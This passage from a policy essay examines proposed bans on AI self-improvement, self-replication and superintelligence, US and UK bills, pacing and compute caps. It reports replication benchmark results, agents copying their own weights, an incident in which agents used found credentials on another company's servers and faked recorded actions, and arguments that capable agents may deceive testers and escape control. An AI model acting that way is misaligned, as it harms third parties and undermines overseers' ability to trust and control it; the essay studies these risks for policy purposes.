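*A Narrow Path* forbids AI to have "a major role" in research that improves AI, but allows it to write "trivial functions" and correct typos. Miotti says it would be a clear breach if GPT-4 considerably helped to develop GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5 or to design chips would be legal. He would leave the cases in between to the courts.

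ControlAI also limits the ban to what it calls found systems, meaning AI that developers produce by mathematical optimization instead of writing by hand. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI said this limit left most innocuous software untouched. A commenter asked whether the category still covered nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. It does, because every large language model is a found system.

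Anthropic's use of Claude to develop AI is now the hardest case for such bans. The company's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code accepted into its shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

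In October 2024, the blogger starship006 (2024) objected that nobody could tell a major contribution from a minor one, and that the rule would be either too strict to implement or too weak to be useful. Claude's contribution at Anthropic was probably still minor then. It is hard to call it minor now, so the ban has become easier to apply to the leading companies, but they would give up far more by obeying it.

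A legislator who wanted a sharper test could choose among at least three.

| Rule | Anthropic in August 2026 | How a company could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each change | Lawful, if someone approved every merge | Approve changes without reading them |
| AI leads no more than 25% of the research | Slightly over the limit | Name a person as leader of more projects |
| AI makes research no more than three times as fast | Unclear | Overestimate how fast research would go without AI |

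Approval is the easiest to audit, and ControlAI moved toward it in its later draft bill. But Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 14% of plainly dangerous commands, and a flawed training method is much harder to spot than a dangerous command. An approval rule would also need to cover more than code, because developers commonly use one model to grade another's answers during training, so a model can shape its successor through the grades it gives.

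The share of research that AI leads comes closer to measuring what ControlAI fears, because it indicates who is making the decisions. But it doesn't measure the pace of research, since AI's share could stay at 25% while a company does ten times as much research.

The acceleration of AI research is the measure that best matches the danger, since an intelligence explosion is by definition a matter of speed. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan for managing advanced AI in which the preparatory phase ends when AI speeds up AI research labor roughly threefold. Measuring this requires an estimate of how fast the same researchers would work without AI. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speedup. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI does 80% of that work instantly. They then finish in 76% of the time they used to need, so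 research goes only about 1.3 times as fast.

Spending on AI is easier to check because a regulator could verify it from a company's accounts. A chart that Willison (2026) discusses on his weblog shows OpenAI's AI spending per researcher rising about fourfold between June and late August 2026. He guesses that employees had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. However, spending measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much they get out of it.

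The programmer Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, suggests a rule with no threshold. Under this rule, the company with the top-ranked model may not use it for frontier research, but everyone else may. Howard, who opposes slowing down, claims that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. That doesn't follow, because the second-placed company could use the best model to build a better one, take the lead, and free its rival to do the same.

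In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib doubts that self-improvement is as dangerous as most people assume. He argues that an AI with its own goals would have the same reason as humans to fear a more capable successor it couldn't control. He wants regulators to concentrate on other risks. His argument applies to an AI that decides for itself whether to improve, whereas Claude did its research because Anthropic assigned it.

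### Copying and escaping

ControlAI's ban on breaking out overlaps with the Beijing line on copying, because a model that copies itself to an outside server has left its environment. To replicate, a model has to obtain money and computing power, get its own weights, install them on new machines and keep the copy running. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests these steps separately, with 86 tasks in 20 groups.

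Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that fails 93% of its attempts could still score over 50% (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Models could rent cloud servers and steal weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long.

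The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reported that two leading models scored above 60% on its replication tests, compared with about 5% for models from 2023. The Institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no model try unprompted. Separate tests can make replication look easier than it is, because a real attempt has to get through every step. With a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, an attempt would succeed about 13% of the time. But these results also predate the current models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found real credentials and ran code on another company's servers. Those would be useful steps toward replication, although the agents were pursuing a different goal.

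Whether a model is "able" to copy itself also depends on where its weights are. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave agents access to the machine that held their own weights. An agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 made a working copy in 50% of trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 90%. Neither was among the strongest models of its day, but copying an unguarded file takes little skill. Read literally, the Beijing line would forbid almost any competent agent with open weights. When the weights are private, much of the obstacle is the company's security, so a regulator would have to inspect that security as much as the model.

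Hacking raises a similar difficulty. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists breaking into computer systems as a red line, but security firms do this with permission to find their clients' weak points. Banning the ability would take away their tools. The firms could keep them if only unauthorized break-ins were banned, but that rule would have applied to OpenAI's agents only after they had attacked Hugging Face.

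ControlAI complains in *Designing the DIP* that groups like METR develop tests for dangerous behavior but cannot make companies act on the results. This is a fair description of the replication tests, since no law sets a maximum acceptable score.

### Whether anyone can bound a general model

Some systems, such as Miotti's examples of AlphaFold and an image classifier that looks for cancer, easily meet the standard for boundedness. The standard is harder for large general models to meet, because developers may still be discovering what a model can do a year after testing it.

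ControlAI would require a developer to make a robust safety case only for "capabilities of concern", such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than a complete inventory of a system's capabilities. Miotti thinks general systems could pass in principle, though nobody has yet built one that does. For example, a developer might show that a model had not been trained on any chemistry and couldn't have inferred it from the rest of its training data.

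O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked this knowledge and resisted a good deal of retraining meant to restore it, but they could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt. A developer could therefore bound a model's knowledge this way, but bounding its abilities would also require excluding search tools and long documents.

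The method works for subjects that a model doesn't need to know. It is much less promising for hacking, because finding flaws in software takes similar skills to repairing them, and customers pay for the ability to repair them. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer could make. An inability argument claims that the system couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, and after July OpenAI could hardly make that claim about the models it was testing. The other three rely on safeguards that would contain the system, evidence that it wouldn't misuse its abilities, or the judgment of AI advisers at least as credible as human experts.

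If ControlAI's third condition required models to be incapable of the prohibited actions, it would probably forbid every leading general model. If it accepted good safeguards instead, it would closely resemble the safety case that Aguirre demands for his RT-3 tier. Starship006 prefers the looser approach, with tests of whether the safeguards hold, because it would burden developers less.

*Bounded AI might be viable* proposes a middle course, limiting which abilities a system combines. It posits one threshold above which a combination becomes very useful and another above which it becomes catastrophic, with a bounded system falling between the two. Nobody knows how wide that gap is, and for software engineering it may be very narrow.

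### Forbidding what tests can't detect

Unlike limits on computing power, these bans target the danger itself. A compute cap stops a large model even if it only translates novels, but misses a small one that can spread across the internet. However, inspectors can find an ability only in a system that already has it, and by then someone may have stolen or released the weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* adds that dangerous abilities may become apparent only once people are using a system in the real world.

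This objection is weaker against the ban on self-improvement, because inspectors can watch how a company does its research and could intervene before a stronger successor exists. For the other abilities, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would require companies to show that an AI won't use forbidden capabilities "before they run it". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from September 2024, likewise puts the burden of proof on developers. But training a model already involves running it, and most evidence about what it will do comes from running it further.

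Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, conclude that some systems cannot be tested both safely and reliably. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose actions by how well those actions serve a goal far into the future. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people might otherwise interfere with its plan. A capable agent may behave well if it recognizes a test, and a test realistic enough to fool it may give it a real chance to do harm. OpenAI's July test fits the second half of this argument, since it revealed how far the agents would go by letting them act.

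Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. The ban would not apply to AlphaFold, however capable it became. Governments would tightly control the resources needed to build the banned agents and require developers to report relevant work, so that a regulator could act before training, without waiting for a dangerous ability to appear.

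The terms "sufficiently capable" and "long-term" are hard to define. If regulators judge capability by resources, the rule has the weaknesses of compute as a proxy. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) points out that compute thresholds miss abilities a model gains from thinking longer when it runs, and proposes looking at the sequences of actions an agent takes on its own. Under either approach, "long-term" remains unclear. An agent that works overnight on a company's software plans over hours, which few people would call long-term, but the same training methods could extend its planning to months. The ban would also lose much of the precision that makes ability bans attractive. It would outlaw a sufficiently capable agent that scheduled a shipping firm's deliveries a year ahead, regardless of any evidence that the agent had behaved well.

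## Calls and bills to prohibit superintelligence, and their reception

A campaign can ask governments to forbid superintelligence itself instead of listing forbidden abilities. This demand is short, and people who agree on little else can sign it. Lawmakers then have to decide which systems count as superintelligence, and someone has to decide when the ban may end.

### The Statement and its two conditions

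The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition it calls for. Most scientists would have to agree that development "will be done safely and controllably", and the public would have to give its "strong" support, which the Statement calls buy-in. The Future of Life Institute counts 71,390 signatures on its page for the Statement, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

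The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists many of the first signatories. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed.

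The signatories don't all want the same thing. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the Statement as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry thinks that by definition nobody could control it. All four can support the same statement while nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. If scientists found a way, Russell and Fry would presumably disagree about whether to let developers go ahead, with Russell in favor and Fry opposed.

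The Institute also describes superintelligence in two ways. The Statement's page has AI that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release has "most" tasks. A model that outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks would meet only the second description.

The Statement doesn't say who would certify its conditions. To judge whether there is a scientific consensus, governments could ask national academies, survey researchers, or set up a standing panel like the one that assesses climate research. Each method requires deciding who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know the leading systems best work for the companies that build them, and excluding them would lose much of the relevant knowledge. If 90% of a panel judged a plan safe but the other 10% included Hinton and Bengio, it is unclear whether that would be a broad consensus.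 The experts would also have to agree on an acceptable level of risk, since some might call a 1% chance of catastrophe safe and others might call it reckless.

The requirement that development "will be done safely" is also difficult to assess, because one developer's method might be safe and a rival's dangerous. Scientists would have to judge particular plans, so in practice the requirement might resemble Aguirre's safety cases more than a single judgment about the technology.

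Governments could measure public buy-in with polls, a referendum or a vote in the legislature. They would also have to decide whether one country's approval is enough for a technology that could endanger everyone. Public buy-in may also depend on scientific agreement. In the Institute's American poll, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If scientists did agree, many of these people might drop their objection, so requiring public buy-in as well may add less protection than it seems to.

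### What polls and elections show

The Institute, which was campaigning for the ban, released that poll together with the Statement. The release also reports 73% support for robust regulation and 5% for "the current status quo of unregulated development", paraphrasing the poll's questions. Wording like this probably favors the campaign, because few people would choose something described as unregulated. A question about delaying new medicines might have produced quite different numbers.

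Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

The congressional elections of November 2026 provide newer but less direct evidence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined two subjects, and data centers may account for much of the answer. Crowell & Moring also count more than 40 successful local measures to restrict data centers. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives a lower figure, about 33 of roughly 45, and says that voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Votes cast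 for those reasons may not reflect any view on superintelligence.

### The two bills compared

Press reports differ on when the American bill was introduced. On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some outlets reported this as the bill's introduction, including MeriTalk in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). According to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate, they introduced the bill on 23 September. Landes lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

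Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September, five days after the American bill was announced but two weeks before it was introduced. Miotti can therefore call the British bill the world's first to prohibit superintelligence.

| | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden system | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming the relevant human authorities |
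| Forbidden acts | Development and deployment | Development, deployment and operation |
| Limits on earlier stages | A pause on advanced AI, and a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | Monitoring and restriction of "precursors" |
| Who enforces it | A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with an expert advisory board | The government, which would gain new powers over precursors |
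| Duties abroad | Seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls | Lead an international coalition for a ban |

The British ban on operation could matter if a British company runs a superintelligence built in another country. In a similar American case, a prosecutor would have to argue that running the foreign system counts as deploying it.

The two bills define "precursor" differently. The British bill uses it for resources or inputs that could materially contribute to superintelligence, according to Mondaq, which would probably include chips. The American bill uses it for what a system can do, such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, or modifying its own functions, according to Roll Call. Representative Greg Casar also said that the bill targets AI that builds more advanced AI without human input, according to Common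 Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A company like Anthropic, whose model leads part of its research under human supervision, would want to know how much human input is enough to avoid the ban.

The American pause would go further, covering systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the new department has a working review process, Landes reports. By the common outside estimate, the 2023 model GPT-4 took about twice that, so the pause would stop companies from developing even a new model trained with as much computation as GPT-4. An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), set a threshold ten times higher and used it only for a testing program.

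After the pause, developers would have to submit a plan before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would have to give the head of the department full access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. That official could also redefine "advanced" as the technology develops.

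Neither bill makes the Statement's two conditions the test for lifting its restrictions. The American ban on superintelligence is permanent, and only the pause would end, when the department's rules are in place. Sanders's earlier bill to halt construction of AI data centers, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*, does quote the Statement in its findings.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

The American definition of superintelligence that Sanders and Casar gave on 3 September would have put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the same day, at serious risk of prohibition. The definition includes AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, which would have been evidence that the definition covered it. The clause about modification would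 have made it harder to argue otherwise, since a change of harness alone greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

The later wording requires a system to exceed people across most domains. Whether Astra does so depends on which people and which domains a court chooses. GPT-5 got full marks in two of the ten domains on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, where full marks mean only that a model matches a well-educated adult. Astra is much stronger, but it would have to surpass people in at least six of the ten to meet the requirement. If the comparison is with the best expert in each field, Astra almost certainly doesn't qualify.

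The second part of the American definition is about disempowering humanity, and nothing in the public record suggests that Astra could do that. The September summary originally added "undermining the U.S. government", which is much easier to meet, because a system that could disrupt a few federal agencies might qualify. The later release refers only to overthrowing the government.

Astra's greatest difficulty under the American bill would be the ban on precursor characteristics. Any capable language model can write a convincing lie on request, and OpenAI's agents faked some of their recorded actions during the Hugging Face incident. A coding agent can also edit the scaffold it runs in, which is arguably modifying its own functions. Read literally, the bill could therefore forbid Astra and most of its rivals without proof that they are superintelligent. The sponsors raised the threshold for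 superintelligence in September, but the ban on precursor characteristics could make that change much less important than it appears. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would need to interpret these characteristics narrowly if Congress wants companies to be able to keep selling ordinary chatbots.

The British definition covers an AI system, whether or not it has general intelligence, that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities. Some of these verbs require much less capability than others. Neutralizing the police would be extraordinarily hard, but a good hacking agent might circumvent a regulator's computer systems. The requirement of serious damage would probably exclude Astra for now, though a security service that tested it might conclude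 otherwise.

It also matters which version of Astra the government examines. The British bill would ban development as well as deployment, so any version that OpenAI tests without its cyber filters would presumably count. A company might then offer a lawful product based on a model that was unlawful to develop.

AlphaFold is lawful under both the British and American definitions, but the two can classify other systems differently. A system that was superb only at hacking could be a superintelligence under the British definition, but not under the American bill, which requires a system to exceed people across most domains. A passive system that surpassed the best doctors, lawyers and mathematicians would be a superintelligence under the American bill, but might be lawful under the British definition if it had no way to act against the authorities. If Nielsen is right that knowledge is the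 main danger, the British definition leaves a large gap.

### The British government's refusal

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that a ban isn't the right approach. But it said it was exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*.

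Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants a single independent oversight body and a bill that sorts AI by risk and puts heavier duties on riskier systems. In response, a government spokesperson pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute as the best-resourced in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The committee's plan resembles the EU's AI Act more than a ban, and ministers might find it easier to accept. But so far they have also rejected a "kill switch" for turning off an AI model in an emergency.

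The House of Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026. It probably never took place, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP five days later. If that debate was the first, MPs can't have debated Sobel's bill on 13 November. Private members' bills, which backbenchers introduce without government support, share a small number of Fridays, and those low on the list rarely get any time. Even before 13 November, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to get much further and noted that backbenchers often use such bills to put pressure on the government.

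### Congress and the White House

President Trump rejected the American bill's aim the day before it was introduced. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, and he described AI as a race with China in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. The term now covers AlphaFold and every chatbot in those documents, but the bill uses it for systems that it would ban.

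The White House has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Vice President J.D. Vance has sounded less comfortable, and Miotti quotes him as advising AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

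The bill had little chance in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, but Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day one". On 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech on the Senate floor (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*).

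At that point the two bills were still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so supporters would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. For that, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Unless Trump changes his mind, a ban is unlikely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029.

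Landes doubts that all Democrats will support a bill with 20-year prison sentences. The party also hasn't decided whether to give AI its own committee. Lau and colleagues say some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel because it would take work away from them.

Milder bills may have better prospects. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced by a Democrat and a Republican on 3 September, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Crowell & Moring find support in both parties for a mandatory risk-management framework for leading developers. A law of this kind would resemble California's and New York's, and a developer could comply with it while trying to build superintelligence.

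The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill and spent months sharing a separate American draft with congressional offices of both parties. Miotti says the American draft would ban superintelligence but allow other AI development to continue, so it is probably narrower than the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes a pause. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state safety rules.

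Some people who build advanced AI support the American bill. The Los Angeles Times quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, who said he wasn't speaking for the company, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

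### Pacing instead of a ban

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI favor slowing AI down, which they call pacing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI founder Elon Musk endorsed pacing.

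On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first and longest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. He called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, and others in the industry quickly attacked the proposal. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each level of capability.

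The six-week delay is short. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, it grows by roughly 27% in six weeks. The delay is also short compared with Amodei's own warning of danger within a year.

The 14-day wait could become more important as AI research speeds up. Suppose Anthropic took four months to build each new model using the previous one. If research stopped during the wait, 14 days would make the cycle about 11% longer. If AI shortened the cycle to one week, the same wait would triple it. Researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait, so the actual effect would be smaller. But a fixed wait still slows a runaway process more than a gradual one, which is presumably why Amodei chose it.

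A company that voluntarily paces its AI development doesn't bind its competitors to do the same. The day after these announcements, Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an open-weight Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Altman and Brockman acknowledge the problem and want shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind the others.

Miotti goes further, arguing that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" because the companies would still reach it. This is convincing only if nobody learns anything useful in the meantime. A delay that let researchers find a way to control superintelligence would reduce the threat a good deal, and Bengio signed the Statement hoping for something similar. Miotti's argument is stronger if he means that pacing contains no commitment to stop, since six weeks will pass whether or not anyone has solved the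 problem.

Altman and Brockman's plan is closer to the Statement than Amodei's delay is, since the plan and the Statement both make progress depend on evidence of safety. But Altman and Brockman write about how smart superintelligence should become, as if its arrival were settled. The Statement would forbid superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It would also give the public a say, which their proposed safeguards don't.

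Sanders and Casar also criticize voluntary restraint in their announcement. They say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous for their safeguards, but that none took meaningful steps to keep the promise. Anthropic's November delay is such a step, though a modest one. Casar has said that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and he responds to companies that prefer to set their own limits by saying that no other industry works this way.

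### Objections to the bills

Landes writes that the American ban needs a definition that can survive a constitutional challenge. American courts can strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids, and the sponsors have made the ban harder to defend by describing superintelligence in several ways. Casar's simplest definition, from a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, is AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This definition is the closest to what he and Sanders fear, but a developer might not find out that its system met it until an attempt to turn the system off had failed.

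The bill leaves the details to the new department. This suits the pause, because regulators can count training operations and change the threshold as technology improves. It helps less with the permanent ban, which depends on a comparison with human abilities that experts can't agree how to make. This approach would also give one official great power over a whole industry.

Trump's most frequent objection is foreign competition. Some people in the industry have told Casar that they oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors reply that their bill would make such an agreement American policy and would use export controls against countries that continued development. Casar compares this approach to Cold War arms agreements. Miotti likewise says that any American ban must come with a policy to prevent and deter superintelligence everywhere, beginning with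 bilateral agreements.

These replies are more convincing for the ban than for the pause. Nobody loses much by promising not to build a superintelligence that doesn't yet exist, if rivals soon promise the same. But the pause would take effect immediately and would stop American companies from developing products that Chinese companies could keep improving. If the department took two years to write its rules, foreign developers would have that long to catch up. The sponsors could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the rules or raising the threshold for the pause.

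Critics also worry about lost benefits. Casar's answer, that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, is right for narrow systems. AlphaFold used less than a thousandth of the computation that would trigger the pause, so developers could build much larger narrow systems without reaching the threshold. But many people now use large general models for programming, research and medical questions, and the pause would delay better versions of these models. The objection is weaker against the British bill, which has no such pause, although strict limits on chips or other precursors could have a similar effect.

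The criminal penalties have attracted attention because they are so severe. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and Wilkins reports that employees could also face a 10-year ban from the industry. A company could receive what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a forced, permanent dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the penalties to those for nuclear weapons in their own summary, although Landes attributes the comparison to press coverage.

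The comparison is reasonable as a measure of the harm they fear. It is a weaker guide to criminal law, because an engineer can hardly build a nuclear bomb by accident, while developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. Astra's scores show how much a model's abilities can also depend on the software around it. The summary applies the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, which suggests that an honest mistake wouldn't send a researcher to prison. A careful draft would say this explicitly and protect developers who promptly report an unexpected result. Otherwise, a researcher who discovered that a finished model violated the ban would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

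## Caps on computing power

The American and British bills require someone to judge how capable an AI system is. A limit on computing power avoids this judgment because inspectors can measure computing power directly. In the notes to its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI says that it would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand.

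Aguirre adds that hardware is much easier to control than software. Anyone can send a program across a border for almost nothing, but chips for advanced AI are scarce, expensive and extremely hard to make. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the great majority, and a few firms such as NVIDIA, AMD and Google design them. He therefore thinks a government could verify a legal limit if a handful of companies cooperated, partly through controls built into the chips.

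### Two caps a thousandfold apart

Under Aguirre's plan, developers would report the computation behind any model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s while running. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually attach cryptographic proof of the figures to every output. The plan would cap models at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP/s while running, 100 times the reporting thresholds.

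A cluster working at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach the total cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s very roughly with 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, so his speed cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at half their top speed, 100,000 H100s would need nearly eight months to reach the total cap. The speed cap applies only to running a model, so a company could train on a larger cluster and finish sooner.

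These equivalences depend on what counts as an operation. Aguirre also equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 100 of the newer B200 chips, together worth about $5 million, but B200s are that fast only when they use shorter, less precise numbers. MIRI's draft treaty counts either the operations a developer performs or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't lower its total by calculating less precisely.

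MIRI's proposed treaty sets far lower limits than Aguirre's proposal. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. The treaty would ban larger training runs. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. Many existing models have open weights, so governments can't stop people from running them but could still prevent major changes.

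The largest group of chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored has the computing power of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At top speed, such a group would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The table below compares these limits with existing laws, the American bill and outside estimates for some well-known models. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models, come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the treaty and published a shorter version of the paper in 2026.

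| Training compute (FLOP) | Model | Rule that starts here |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁰ | AlphaFold | – |
| 10²² | – | MIRI: monitoring and approval |
| 10²³ | – | MIRI: ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | – | MIRI: ban on new models |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | – |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B | – |
| 10²⁵ | – | Aguirre: reporting; EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk; American bill: pause |
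| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | – |
| 10²⁶ | – | California, New York and Illinois: safety duties |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI's Grok 4 | – |
| 10²⁷ | – | Aguirre: ban |

The two caps would allow very different models. Under Aguirre's, a company could train a model with 50 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 used 20 times the compute that MIRI's cap would allow, and gpt-oss-120B, which can run on a single data-center chip, used five times the limit. MIRI estimates that 50 to 100 models were already above its limit in mid-2025. People could keep using them, but their successors would have to be trained with much less compute. MIRI set the limit below the state of the art as a buffer against better algorithms. Its proposed treaty would also presume that anyone training above its limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent.

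When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025, it was more than anyone had used, but that has probably changed. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest models would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025 and reached about 4 × 10²⁷ by late 2026. This is only an extrapolation, because leading developers rarely publish their totals, but they can afford that much compute. Epoch AI estimates on its *Publications* page that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Aguirre meant his cap to stop future models, but it may now cover some that companies already sell.

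Other proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Miotti and Wasil to let only a multinational consortium build models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Another plan, by Bilge, would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, which helps explain why the proposals differ so much.

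### Counting what went into an answer

Aguirre starts from a model's output instead of its training run and counts every earlier computation that could have changed that output, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and generating the answer. If another AI produced some of the input, he counts its computation too. He counts back only to the last point where a human significantly changed the material.

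This rule gives very different results for three common practices:

- **Fine-tuning.** A hospital adapts a model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using another 10²² FLOP. The total is still about 5 × 10²⁶, even though the hospital did almost none of the work.
- **Distillation.** A company spends 10²⁴ FLOP training a small model on the outputs of a model that took 5 × 10²⁶. The small model's total is at least 5.01 × 10²⁶.
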